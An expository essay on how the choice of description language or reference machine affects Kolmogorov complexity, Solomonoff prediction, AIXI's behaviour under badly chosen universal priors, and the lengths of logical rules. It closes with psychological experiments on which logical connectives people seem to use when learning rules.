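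Chaitin's machine used a version of LISP, a programming language based on lists. In one version of his course *The Limits of Mathematics*, he shows that the complexity of any string x is at most twice its length plus 140 bits. He proves this with a LISP program, and the 140 bits are the length of that program, which has 20 characters at seven bits each. The program reads a string in which every bit appears twice, and stops when it meets two bits that differ. It is in effect an interpreter for a simple language that describes a string by doubling each of its bits.

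The same theorem has a constant of 168 bits in the course's *Alternative Version* and 469 bits in the version called *The Book*. The constant rises from 140 to 168 bits because the alternative dialect puts parentheses around a function's name when calling it without inputs. The program makes two such calls, so it needs four more characters, or 28 bits. Those four parentheses shift the odds by a factor of 268 million against a hypothesis whose program makes these two calls, relative to a rival whose program makes none.

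### Running every small Turing machine

An interpreter's length gives only an upper limit on how much longer a description can become. Finding the actual changes would require knowing the complexities themselves, which no program can compute in general. Chaitin also shows, in another version of his course, that a formal system of complexity N cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above N + 4,872 bits.

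One can estimate the complexity of very short strings by running a very large number of small programs, counting how often each string comes out, and converting the frequencies into bits. This works because the coding theorem relates a string's complexity to the probability that a random program prints it. If that probability is 1/1,024, the complexity is 10 bits, to within a constant that is the same for all strings.

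Soler-Toscano and colleagues did this with Turing machines, which move along a tape of 0s and 1s and follow a table of instructions. The table has an entry for each combination of internal state and tape symbol. With n states there are (4n + 2)^(2n) possible tables, or about 11 billion machines with four states and 26.6 trillion with five. Each machine started on a blank tape, and its output was the stretch of tape it had visited. To cover all the five-state machines, the team generated four elevenths of them and used symmetries to infer the results for the rest. The calculation still took 18 days on 25 processors.

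Some machines never stop, so the team cut each run off after 500 steps. To test this cutoff, they ran 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 stopped after step 500. The full calculation produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. The string "1" came from 17.5 percent of the machines that stopped, which makes its estimated complexity 2.5 bits.

They then compared these estimates with earlier ones from four-state machines, which had produced 1,832 strings. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is the average for unrelated ones. No string's estimated complexity differed by more than about 5 bits, on a scale that ran up to 30. A few strings changed places, including 000100 and 101001.

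The 5-bit figure is better treated as a lower limit on the invariance constant, though the team treats it as an estimate. The constant has to cover every string, and the comparison covers only 1,832 short ones. The largest difference also grows as the comparison includes rarer strings, from 2.8 bits for the most frequent quarter to 5.0 bits for all of them.

Other comparisons between closely related machines gave similar results. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.98 between three-state and four-state machines, with 17 of 128 strings out of place. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) compares ordinary Turing machines with ones that move around a grid, and finds a correlation of 0.9998. But the grid machines include all the ordinary ones, because a grid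 machine that never moves up or down is an ordinary machine. These experiments show that enlarging a family of machines barely changes the ranking, but not what happens when the design is different.

### Comparing different kinds of language

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) had already compared small Turing machines with cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to the states of their neighbors. The larger hope was that natural models of computation would rank strings alike. According to *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020), Turing machines, cellular automata and Post tag systems agree in the shape and ranking of their outputs. (A tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end.) Chaitin, commenting on this work, concluded that the "dreaded theoretical hole" in the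 theory was less serious in practice than people had assumed.

*On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (Zenil and Delahaye, 2009) compared how often Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems produce each short string. It sampled 2,000 systems of each kind, ran them for 100 steps, and cut the outputs into pieces of equal length. For four-bit pieces, the correlation between Turing machines and cellular automata was 0.37, and tag systems had a correlation below 0.05 with either. For seven-bit pieces, no pair of models had a correlation above 0.04. All three models produce a few strings very often and most strings rarely, but in these samples the frequent strings mostly differed from one model to another.

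Leyva-Acosta and colleagues made a cleaner test with the language IMP2, which they had not designed to either resemble the Turing machines or differ from them. They ran all 2.2 trillion IMP2 programs of up to 40 bits and compared the output frequencies with those of the four-state and five-state Turing machines. The overall correlation was 0.85, but among strings of the same length it was 0.0 for every length from three to six bits.

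The IMP2 and Turing machine rankings showed essentially no agreement beyond the fact that longer strings are harder to print. Across the 126 strings of one to six bits, their overall correlation was 0.851. Two rankings that both put shorter strings before longer ones, but are otherwise unrelated, have an expected correlation of 0.850.

The correlation is probably exactly zero because of two conventions about output. IMP2's memory holds numbers, which it converts into strings at the end, and Leyva-Acosta and colleagues observe that its ranking closely follows numerical order, so a string such as 000 counts as simpler than 111. In the Turing machine experiments, 0 and 1 play symmetrical roles, so 000 and 111 always tie. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a string leaves its place in the Turing machine ranking unchanged, but moves it to the same distance from the other end of the numerical order. Each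 string's contribution to the correlation is therefore cancelled by that of its swapped counterpart, and the correlation between any two such rankings is exactly zero.

The zeros are therefore not evidence of a deep difference in what the languages can express. Every language needs an output convention, and this ordinary choice was enough to change the ranking of strings at every length. The method could still detect a ranking, since within IMP2 a string's frequency and the length of its shortest known program had a correlation of about 0.92 at each string length. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that IMP2 might come to resemble the other models if one ran far more programs. The invariance theorem does not guarantee this, because it is consistent with two universal machines ranking short strings differently no matter how many programs are run.

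### Is a few hundred bits a lot?

Defenders of program length as a measure of simplicity often reply that the constant between sensible languages is only a few hundred bits. Tromp notes that Leonid Levin, another founder of the theory, asked for a measure with constants of that size relative to other natural measures. Tromp's interpreters show that this can be done, at least for languages designed to be as small as possible, but for C the constant is in the thousands of bits.

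Three hundred bits is less than 40 bytes, a tiny fraction of any photograph or long document. The choice between two compact languages therefore hardly affects a measurement of how much information a large file contains. The extra error it can cause over a long run of predictions is also limited.

The constant can matter when comparing two hypotheses, because each may be only a few hundred bits long. In binary lambda calculus, Tromp has a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, and a 167-bit program that prints an endless sequence with a 1 at each prime number and a 0 everywhere else. The programs differ in length by 112 bits. This is less than the constant of about 130 bits for translating from combinatory logic, so the theorem does not guarantee that combinatory logic ranks the two patterns in the same order.

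Data can make up for a shift of this size, but it may take a lot. For the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, about 207 tosses were enough to overcome 6 bits, but overcoming 300 bits would take more than 10,000.

The bound describes the worst case, however, and actual differences can be far smaller. Tromp compares his 167-bit program for the primes with a 23-byte (184-bit) program in Haskell, a much larger language with a library of ready-made functions. The two programs differ by only 17 bits, although a Haskell interpreter would surely take thousands of bits. The comparison is a little loose because the Haskell program lists the primes as numbers. A 17-bit difference still changes the odds by a factor of about 131,000 if the rival hypothesis has the same length in both languages.

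"A few hundred bits" is a fair estimate of the worst-case difference between two very small languages, and an underestimate for most languages people use. It is no reason to think that the shift between two particular hypotheses is negligible. Finding that shift requires writing both hypotheses as briefly as possible in both languages and counting the bits.

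## Solomonoff prediction and AIXI with a badly chosen machine

The Solomonoff prior gives a probability to every sequence of data, so one can use it to predict without choosing a hypothesis. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the prior probability of the data so far followed by a 1, divided by the prior probability of the data so far. Different reference machines give different predictions, but the invariance constant limits the total extra prediction error from using one machine instead of another. This limit is more useful to someone who makes millions of equally important predictions than to someone who cares mainly about the first few. The limit does not protect an agent whose actions determine what it observes.

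### What a change of machine costs

Write M_U(x) for the Solomonoff prior of a sequence x on machine U. If U has a c-bit interpreter for another machine, V, a stream of random bits begins with that interpreter with probability 2^−c, and U then behaves like V. So for every sequence x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^−c × M_V(x)

In the usual terminology, M_U *dominates* M_V. If an interpreter of d bits lets V run U's programs, M_V also dominates M_U, with d in place of c.

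The standard penalty for a probabilistic prediction is its log-loss, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and ten bits for 1/1,024. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give M(x), the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to −log₂ M(x). *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) takes logarithms of the inequality to show that U's total loss exceeds V's by at most c bits. This bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source.

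Solomonoff's own bound compares the predictor with the truth. Suppose that a computable random process μ generates the data, and that the shortest program for μ has K(μ) bits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states the bound as

expected value of (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

Here h_t measures the error of the t-th prediction. To compute it, we take the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities of each possible symbol, square their difference, and add up the results. The total error over infinitely many predictions is finite, so the errors must shrink toward zero. Moving to a machine that needs a c-bit interpreter raises the bound on this total by at most c × ln 2, which is 208 for a 300-bit interpreter.

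For example, Tromp's 167-bit program prints an endless sequence that marks the prime numbers. A predictor based on a machine that runs this program gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^−167, so its total loss is at most 167 bits. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, which can therefore happen at most 167 times. On a machine that needs a 300-bit interpreter to run the program, the limit rises to 467. Young notes that a poor enough machine can make such bounds arbitrarily large.

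### Where the loss can fall

A loss of 300 bits over a million observations averages 0.0003 bits per observation. A predictor that loses this much each time gives each actual outcome about 0.02 percent less probability than its rival does, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

But the bound limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. The predictor could lose all 300 bits in its first thirty predictions, by giving each actual outcome a probability of 1/1,024 when its rival gave it a probability near 1. If those thirty predictions are about whether a reactor design is safe, and the rest are about the reactor's hourly output, the average loss is a very poor measure of the harm.

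A prior can incur all of its extra loss relative to the ordinary prior M_U on a single prediction. For example, a prior could put all but 2^−300 of its weight on the hypothesis that every bit is 1, and the remaining 2^−300 on M_U. If the first bit is 0, this prior loses 300 bits more than M_U on that bit. The 0 also rules out the all-ones hypothesis, so the two priors make identical predictions from the second bit on.

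This construction adjusts weights by hand instead of choosing a machine, but some universal machine produces the same prior. One can also define a universal prior as a weighted average over all computable hypotheses (strictly, a slightly larger class), where every weight is positive and a program can approximate the weights from below. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that these averages are exactly the priors that universal machines produce. So for any computable hypothesis, there is a universal machine whose prior gives it 99.9 percent of the weight.

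*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* accepts that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. Hutter lists predicting short sequences among the theory's problems, and by "short" he means shorter than a typical interpreter, which can be thousands of bits long. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) adds that the constants become large when the comparison is with a specialized method that exploits background information.

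The bound on total loss can also be too pessimistic. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one image, and the image takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows almost a million errors. But the first copy of the image contains nearly all the information about the source. A sharper bound, based on the complexity of the source given the data so far, allows only a few errors after that copy. This bound still includes a constant that depends on the machine.

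### Why the priors converge

With enough data, predictors based on different machines usually come to agree. M_U gives every event at least 2^−c times the probability that M_V gives it. Because each prior dominates the other in this way, both give probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people whose priors meet this condition should each be certain that their predictions, even about the distant future, will converge as they see the same data.

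Suppose the data come from M_V. On each prediction, someone who uses M_U then loses, on average, at least as much as someone who uses M_V. The expected extra losses add up to at most c bits over an endless future, so they must shrink toward zero.

Predictions made using different description languages can converge even though changing the language permanently shifts the relative weight of two hypotheses. Data may not outweigh this shift if the hypotheses make the same predictions, but then their relative weight doesn't affect the predictions.

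The theorem allows exceptions, as long as the priors assign them a total probability of zero. Sterkenburg reports that for any two predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. None of these sequences is computable, because on a computable sequence the probability that each predictor assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that convergence cannot justify any prior that people could use. Neth gives a version of Goodman's grue problem, with machines in place of predicates, in which the task is to predict what follows a string of ten zeros. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and is longer. With a "natural" machine like this, the Solomonoff prior favors another zero. But on a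 "gruesome" machine, which has different primitive instructions, the program that switches to ones is shorter, so the prior favors a one.

The gruesome machine need not differ much from the natural one. Hutter shows that after n identical symbols, the probability of a change is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. A program that produces the change has to specify when it happens, which takes about K(n) bits. A standard self-delimiting code takes 7 bits for the number ten and 59 bits for a billion. A shift of 300 bits is therefore more than enough to make a machine favor a one after a billion zeros, even if all its earlier predictions matched the natural machine's.

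Such a machine can make this mistake only finitely many times. Suppose the natural machine prints endless zeros with a 20-bit program, and the gruesome machine needs a 300-bit interpreter to run that program. The gruesome machine's total loss on the zeros is then at most 320 bits, so it can favor a one at most 320 times. But someone who has only the gruesome machine does not know which of its predictions to distrust.

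Defenders of the Solomonoff prior answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because the priors converge. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, then objects that no program can compute the prior, since no program can determine in general which programs will eventually print a given string. Defenders reply that we can approximate it, for example by ending the search for short programs after a fixed time. Allowing more time brings the result closer to the true prior.

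Neth argues that these two answers conflict. An approximation that people can use is itself a computable prior, and computable priors need not converge. This follows from Putnam's argument against Carnap. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time by always writing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (or either bit if the probabilities are equal). The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n, and the complete sequence a probability of zero. The true Solomonoff prior gives this sequence a positive probability, as it does every computable sequence.

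Two approximations can each give a positive probability to the sequence that the other rules out. They then disagree about which events have probability zero, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives a positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives a positive probability to polarization, in which the same evidence drives the two toward complete disagreement. So the difference between the natural and the gruesome machine might never disappear. Two approximations to a single machine's prior might also polarize.

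We could avoid this by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that these approximations would then share a substantive assumption about the world, because each excludes some computable patterns in advance, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to assume only computability. A defender might instead say that the Solomonoff prior is their real prior and the approximations only help with calculation. Neth doubts that a person or machine can have a prior it cannot compute.

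### Testing the dilemma

The argument shows that no prior can be both universal and usable, but not that approximations based on a natural and a gruesome machine will diverge. Suppose two people average over the same list of computable predictors, with weights that differ by at most a factor of 2^300 for each predictor. Each average then dominates the other with a constant of 300 bits, so the bound on total loss holds and the predictions converge, even though both averages can be computable.

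These two people have the blind spots that Neth describes, but the blind spots may not matter much. If the list includes every program that runs within a certain time limit, a sequence can have probability zero only if it takes longer than that to compute. With a generous limit, it seems a mild assumption that the world produces no such sequence. But if the two people use different machines, their lists could differ, because an interpreter slows programs down and a program that meets the time limit on one machine may miss it on the other. Neth's argument would then apply to the difference between the lists.

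A more serious weakness of the convergence reply, which Neth mentions but sets aside, is that it doesn't establish when the predictions will agree. The natural and gruesome machines can give the same predictions for a billion zeros and different predictions for the next bit, even with the exact, uncomputable priors. Anyone with limited data needs to know the size of the constant, which can't be determined from the limiting behavior.

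### Two bad priors for an agent

AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff prediction to choosing actions. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are computable environments, which assign probabilities to observations and rewards given the agent's actions. AIXI weights these environments by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, giving later rewards less weight. Like the Solomonoff prior, AIXI is uncomputable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs universal priors that make AIXI behave very badly, which shows that nothing like the invariance theorem holds for it.

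Their *indifference prior* is for an agent that lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. They start with an ordinary machine and build a new one that first reads m random bits. At each step, the new machine flips the agent's action if that step's random bit is 1, then passes the result to the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine therefore receives random actions whatever the agent does. Under the resulting prior, all policies have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because the earlier random bits carry no information about the later ones.

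This prior requires a machine very different from the ordinary one. Every program needs one extra bit for each step the agent lives, or 1,000 extra bits for an agent that lives for 1,000 steps. The result also fails if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer planned for.

The *dogmatic prior* needs far fewer bits. It is built from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows that policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight through the ordinary mixture.

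Suppose ε is 0.01, so that the hell environment has about 99 percent of the total weight, and rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. An agent that departs from the policy gets 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. If following the policy has an expected reward above 0.01, that is the only optimal action. The same calculation applies at every later step, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.01.

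AIXI never gathers the data that would correct this, because the hell environment and the ordinary mixture differ only in what they predict after a departure from the policy, and AIXI never departs from it. While it follows the policy, both give the same probability to everything it observes, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1.

Suppose AIXI has to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, where the first pays out 10 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. A dogmatic prior for the policy "always play the first" can keep AIXI on the first machine forever. Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets every third bit right and so earns 1/3 per bit on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. In this task, the prior doesn't have this effect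 if the agent cares only about its next reward. When such an agent expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, it loses nothing by guessing differently.

Leike and Hutter estimate that running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 in this example. Switching to a machine with a 7-bit interpreter adds at most 7 bits of log-loss over the whole future for someone who only predicts, but it can make AIXI lose most of the reward it could have earned.

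Nobody would choose the dogmatic machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter say we should consider it unnatural, but no accepted definition of a natural machine excludes it. A less extreme prior could also do similar damage, since an agent will avoid an untried action whenever its prior makes the expected outcome bad enough. Leike and Hutter's results also apply to other Bayesian agents that learn by acting, if the designer can choose any weights for the possible environments.

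### Intelligence and Pareto optimality

These priors also undermine two ways of showing that AIXI is the best possible agent. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with each environment weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the measure and the agent use the same prior.

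AIXI can get almost any score if its prior differs from the one used in the measure that scores it. Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores close to the minimum and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for it, so that AIXI scores close to the minimum too. They can also keep AIXI's prior fixed and change the measure's, putting almost all the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and a reward of 1 forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the highest achievable score under some universal prior.

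Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result does not depend on the machine, but it holds for every policy. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer it to an agent that does nothing.

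### Why a pure predictor escapes

A predictor cannot fall into the dogmatic trap if its predictions do not affect the data it receives. It may start with 99 percent of its weight on a false hypothesis, but it cannot prevent observations that count against that hypothesis. As these arrive, the hypothesis loses weight, and the predictor's extra loss stays within the bound. A false hypothesis keeps its weight only if it predicts the data about as well as the true one, so it does little harm to the predictions.

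Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the true value. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI predicts everything it will observe exactly as well as it would under the ordinary prior, but it is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

The protection depends on how the data arrive, and a system can lose it even if it takes no actions itself. If doctors stop prescribing a drug because a model predicts that it is deadly, the model gets no further data on the drug, and a false prediction can last as long as one caused by a dogmatic prior.

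The usual remedy is for the agent to explore, sometimes taking actions that don't look best. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine it uses. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because the standard compares it only with the best that is still possible. Exploration is much safer in environments where the agent can always get back to where it was. In one class of these, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead comes to act optimally even without a special rule for exploring. If some mistakes are permanent, the agent cannot test whether an action leads to permanent disaster without risking that disaster.

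## Rules written in logic: the effect of the connectives allowed

The invariance theorem applies only to languages in which someone can write an interpreter for another language. Many simpler languages, including propositional logic, are too weak for that. A propositional formula combines yes-or-no features using connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". It has no loops and cannot take another formula as input. Two sets of connectives can express exactly the same rules, yet the extra length a rule needs with the less suitable set can grow with the rule, with no constant limit.

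### The parity rule

The standard example is the parity rule, "an odd number of these n features are present". If the language's primitives include exclusive-or (XOR), a connective that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, the rule can be written as x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR xₙ, which mentions each feature once.

Without XOR, we have to write "x XOR y" as "(x or y) and not (x and y)", which mentions x and y twice each. *The quantum query complexity of read-many formulas* (2011) describes how to build a longer parity rule by halves. We write a formula for each half of the features, then substitute the two formulas for x and y. Each half's formula then appears twice, so doubling the number of features quadruples the mentions. Two features need 4 mentions, four need 16 and eight need 64, or n² for n features when n is a power of two.

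Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can express the parity rule on n features with fewer than n × n mentions of them. *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds* describes his method. Two cases are partners if they differ in one feature and the rule is true of only one of them. The average number of partners per true case, multiplied by the average number per false case, is a lower limit on the number of mentions. Under the parity rule, changing any single feature changes the answer, so every case has n partners and the limit is n × n.

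Suppose each symbol takes 5 bits, which allows for 32 different symbols. If each connective comes before its inputs, formulas need no brackets and a reader can always tell where one ends, so this is a prefix code. With XOR, the rule for eight features has eight mentions and seven connectives, or 75 bits. Without XOR, it has at least 64 mentions and 63 connectives, or at least 635 bits, before counting any "not". The rule "feature 1 is present" takes 5 bits in both languages. Removing XOR therefore shifts the odds between these two rules by at least 560 bits. With 16 features, the shift is at least 2,400 bits.

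Data may never make up for this. Eight features allow only 256 different objects. Suppose the parity rule is true, and the rival hypothesis is that someone labeled each object once by tossing a coin. We can describe the rival with one symbol, which takes 5 bits. It gives the 256 correct labels a probability of 2^−256, so seeing every object provides 256 bits of evidence for parity. With XOR in the language, parity starts 70 bits behind and finishes 186 bits ahead. Without XOR, it starts at least 630 bits behind and finishes at least 374 behind, so a learner that has seen every possible case still concludes that the labels are random. Showing it the same objects again would not help, because both hypotheses predict that the labels will stay the same.

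### How bad the penalty can get

In propositional logic, the penalty for a poor set of connectives is at most a polynomial increase in a formula's length, provided the set can express every rule. *Boolean Basis, Formula Size, and Number of Modal Operators* (Berkholz, Kuske and Schwarz, 2025) describes this 1975 result by Pratt, which holds for translation between any two such sets. The translation first rearranges the formula so that its connectives are not deeply nested, then replaces each connective. Without the first step, the formula can become exponentially longer, because replacing each layer of XOR doubles everything beneath it.

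The rearrangement is not always possible. Modal logic adds an operator for "possibly", and "possibly p" is true in a situation if p is true in some situation accessible from it. Berkholz and his coauthors prove that in the standard version of this logic, removing "if and only if" (the opposite of XOR) can make formulas exponentially longer. Removing "implies" adds little length, because "x implies y" can be written as "not x, or y", which mentions each input once. The connectives whose removal can cause exponential growth are those in which making an input true can make the result either true or false, depending on the other inputs. XOR is one, since adding a feature makes "x XOR y" true if the other feature is absent and false if it is present.

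Restricting the form of a rule can lengthen it even more than removing a connective. Disjunctive normal form, a common format, allows only alternatives joined by "or", each a set of conditions joined by "and". *Separating Circuits* (2021) includes a proof that parity needs 2^(n−1) alternatives in this format, each naming all n features. An alternative that left out a feature would stay true when that feature changed, even though the right answer would change. So each alternative covers just one case, and eight features require 128 alternatives with 1,024 mentions of features. Allowing a few more layers of nesting does not solve the problem. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no polynomial length is enough for parity if the number of layers is fixed.

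### Letting a language define new terms

Most of this growth comes from writing the same parts repeatedly. If the language lets us name a part and reuse it, we can define y₁ as "x₁ XOR x₂", written out with "and", "or" and "not", then define y₂ as "y₁ XOR x₃" in the same way, and so on. Each additional feature adds one definition of fixed size, so the number of symbols grows in proportion to n instead of n².

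Other ways of counting give the same linear growth. In *CNF Encodings of Parity*, Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues (2022) count clauses, which are sets of conditions joined by "or". They prove that parity needs at least 3n − 9 clauses with named parts, and 4n are enough, compared with 2^(n−1) without named parts. If we count connectives but leave "not" out of the count, Schnorr proved that the minimum is exactly 3(n − 1), a result reviewed in *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015). For eight features, that is 21 connectives, compared with 7 when XOR is a primitive.

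A more powerful kind of definition has blanks. We can define a new connective once as "(x or y) and not (x and y)", where x and y are the blanks, and then use it anywhere. In the 5-bit code, this definition takes nine symbols, including one to mark it as a definition. The rest of the formula is the same as in the language with XOR.

| What the language allows | Symbols for n features | Symbols for 8 features | Bits for 8 features |
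|---|---|---|---|
| XOR as a primitive | 2n − 1 | 15 | 75 |
| "And", "or", "not", and definitions of new connectives | 2n + 8 | 24 | 120 |
| "And", "or", "not", and names for repeated parts | 9n − 10 | 62 | 310 |
| "And", "or" and "not" only | at least 2n² − 1 | at least 127 | at least 635 |
| Disjunctive normal form | at least n2ⁿ − 1 | at least 2,047 | at least 10,235 |

A language that can define connectives can add any connective it lacks, using a definition whose length does not depend on the rule. The definition acts as an interpreter, and its length, 45 bits here, is a small invariance constant. With this definition, the learner who sees all 256 objects favors parity by 141 bits. Naming repeated parts helps less, because every use of XOR needs its own definition, and the gap keeps growing with the number of features.

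If a language allows new definitions, a missing primitive adds the length of its definition to a description only once. Otherwise, it may add length every time the primitive would have been useful. Even a single addition can matter, since 45 extra bits make a rule about 35 trillion times less probable under the prior.

Including an unnecessary connective does much less harm than leaving out a useful one. Going from 11 equally likely symbols to 12 lengthens each symbol's ideal codeword by 0.13 bits, so a rule of 20 symbols becomes 2.5 bits longer. Adding a predicate to Carnap's system can do far more harm than adding a connective, because it changes how the language divides the world into kinds. If only the connectives are being chosen and the language doesn't allow definitions, it seems sensible to include too many rather than too few.

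### Inferring people's connectives from what they find easy

Psychologists have tried to work out which connectives people use when they learn rules. They assume people prefer rules that are short in some internal language, then look for the language in which the rules people learn easily are the short ones.

Much of this work builds on *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), in which Feldman tested 215 people on 41 types of rule. The rules sorted drawings of amoebas by three or four features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants saw every amoeba on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with examples of a species separated from the rest, and then classified each one. Feldman measured a rule's length by counting how many times features appeared in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not".

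Longer rules were harder to learn. Length, together with whether the examples were the smaller or the larger group, explained about half of the variation in performance. Length also seemed to explain the consistent order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found in 1961 among six types of rule with three features. Feldman's lengths for the six types matched that order exactly: 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, with the parity rule the longest and hardest.

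The match is less exact than it looks, because Feldman's approximate method for finding short formulas missed some. The third type is listed at six mentions but needs only four: "(c and not b) or not (a or c)". It therefore ties with the second type, although people found the second type easier.

Feldman concluded that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity", but description lengths depend on which connectives the language allows. If XOR were a primitive, the three-feature parity rule would take three mentions, fewer than the third type needs in either language, so the hardest rule would be shorter than one that people found easier. The results are therefore evidence against people using a language in which XOR adds as little length as "and", but they do not show that difficulty is independent of language. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later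 reported that a description-length account also fitted people's learning of a wide range of two-dimensional categories.

### Comparing sets of connectives directly

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) reported a much larger experiment on the choice of primitives. They recruited 1,596 people online to learn the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each person saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, which varied in color and size, and guessed which shapes were wudsy. The correct answers then appeared and stayed on the screen. The word had 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "exactly one other element is blue", and about 20 people learned each meaning from each of two sequences of examples.

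The researchers modeled the participants as Bayesian learners with a simplicity prior, allowing for noise and fading memory. For each candidate language, they fitted the model's parameters, including how readily people use each primitive, to responses from one sequence. They then scored the model's predictions for the other sequence by log-likelihood. The table shows results for the meanings that need only connectives.

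| Connectives in the language | Points behind the best | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 0 | 88% |
| "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | 8 | 88% |
| Disjunctive normal form | 47 | 89% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 130 | 87% |
| "And", "or", "not", "implies" | 144 | 87% |
| "Not both" (NAND) only | 519 | 84% |
| Same connectives as the first row, but no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% |

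The preference for short rules affects the fit far more than the choice among reasonable languages does. The data also suggest fairly clearly that people don't learn as if their only connective were NAND. NAND can express every rule by itself, but it makes ordinary ones long. For example, "circle or blue" becomes "(circle NAND circle) NAND (blue NAND blue)".

The evidence that people have "if and only if" as a primitive is weaker. Adding "if and only if" and "implies" to a language with "and", "or" and "not" improves the score by 130 points, which is about 188 bits if the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual. This would be overwhelming evidence only if every response were independent, but each person gave about 75 responses, and the improvement came mainly from the few meanings that involve XOR. A paired statistical test, with a conservative correction for multiple comparisons, found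 no significant difference between the best language and the one with only "and", "or" and "not". The order of the top four languages also varied between runs of the analysis, although the same four always came out ahead.

This result is compatible with Feldman's. In the fitted model, "if and only if" is a primitive, but its low probability gives it a long codeword. XOR rules can therefore be harder than "or" rules even if people don't build them entirely from "and", "or" and "not". "Circle XOR blue" was indeed harder to learn than "circle or blue".

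The experiment's 108 meanings also did not include any parity rules with three or more features, the rules on which these languages differ most. A parity rule with two features takes four mentions in disjunctive normal form, the same as with free use of "and", "or" and "not", so the good score of disjunctive normal form is little evidence of how people would handle a parity rule with eight features.

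The languages differed more on meanings that refer to other objects in the set. Adding "there exists", "for all" and "there is at most one" to the best set of connectives improved the score by about 2,800 points. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is some color that all the objects share", generally made predictions worse. The best language explained only 66 percent of the variation in responses, and participants never seemed to learn many of the harder meanings. Piantadosi and his coauthors limit their conclusion to what is natural for adults to learn in this kind of task, since people can clearly understand NAND when someone explains it.

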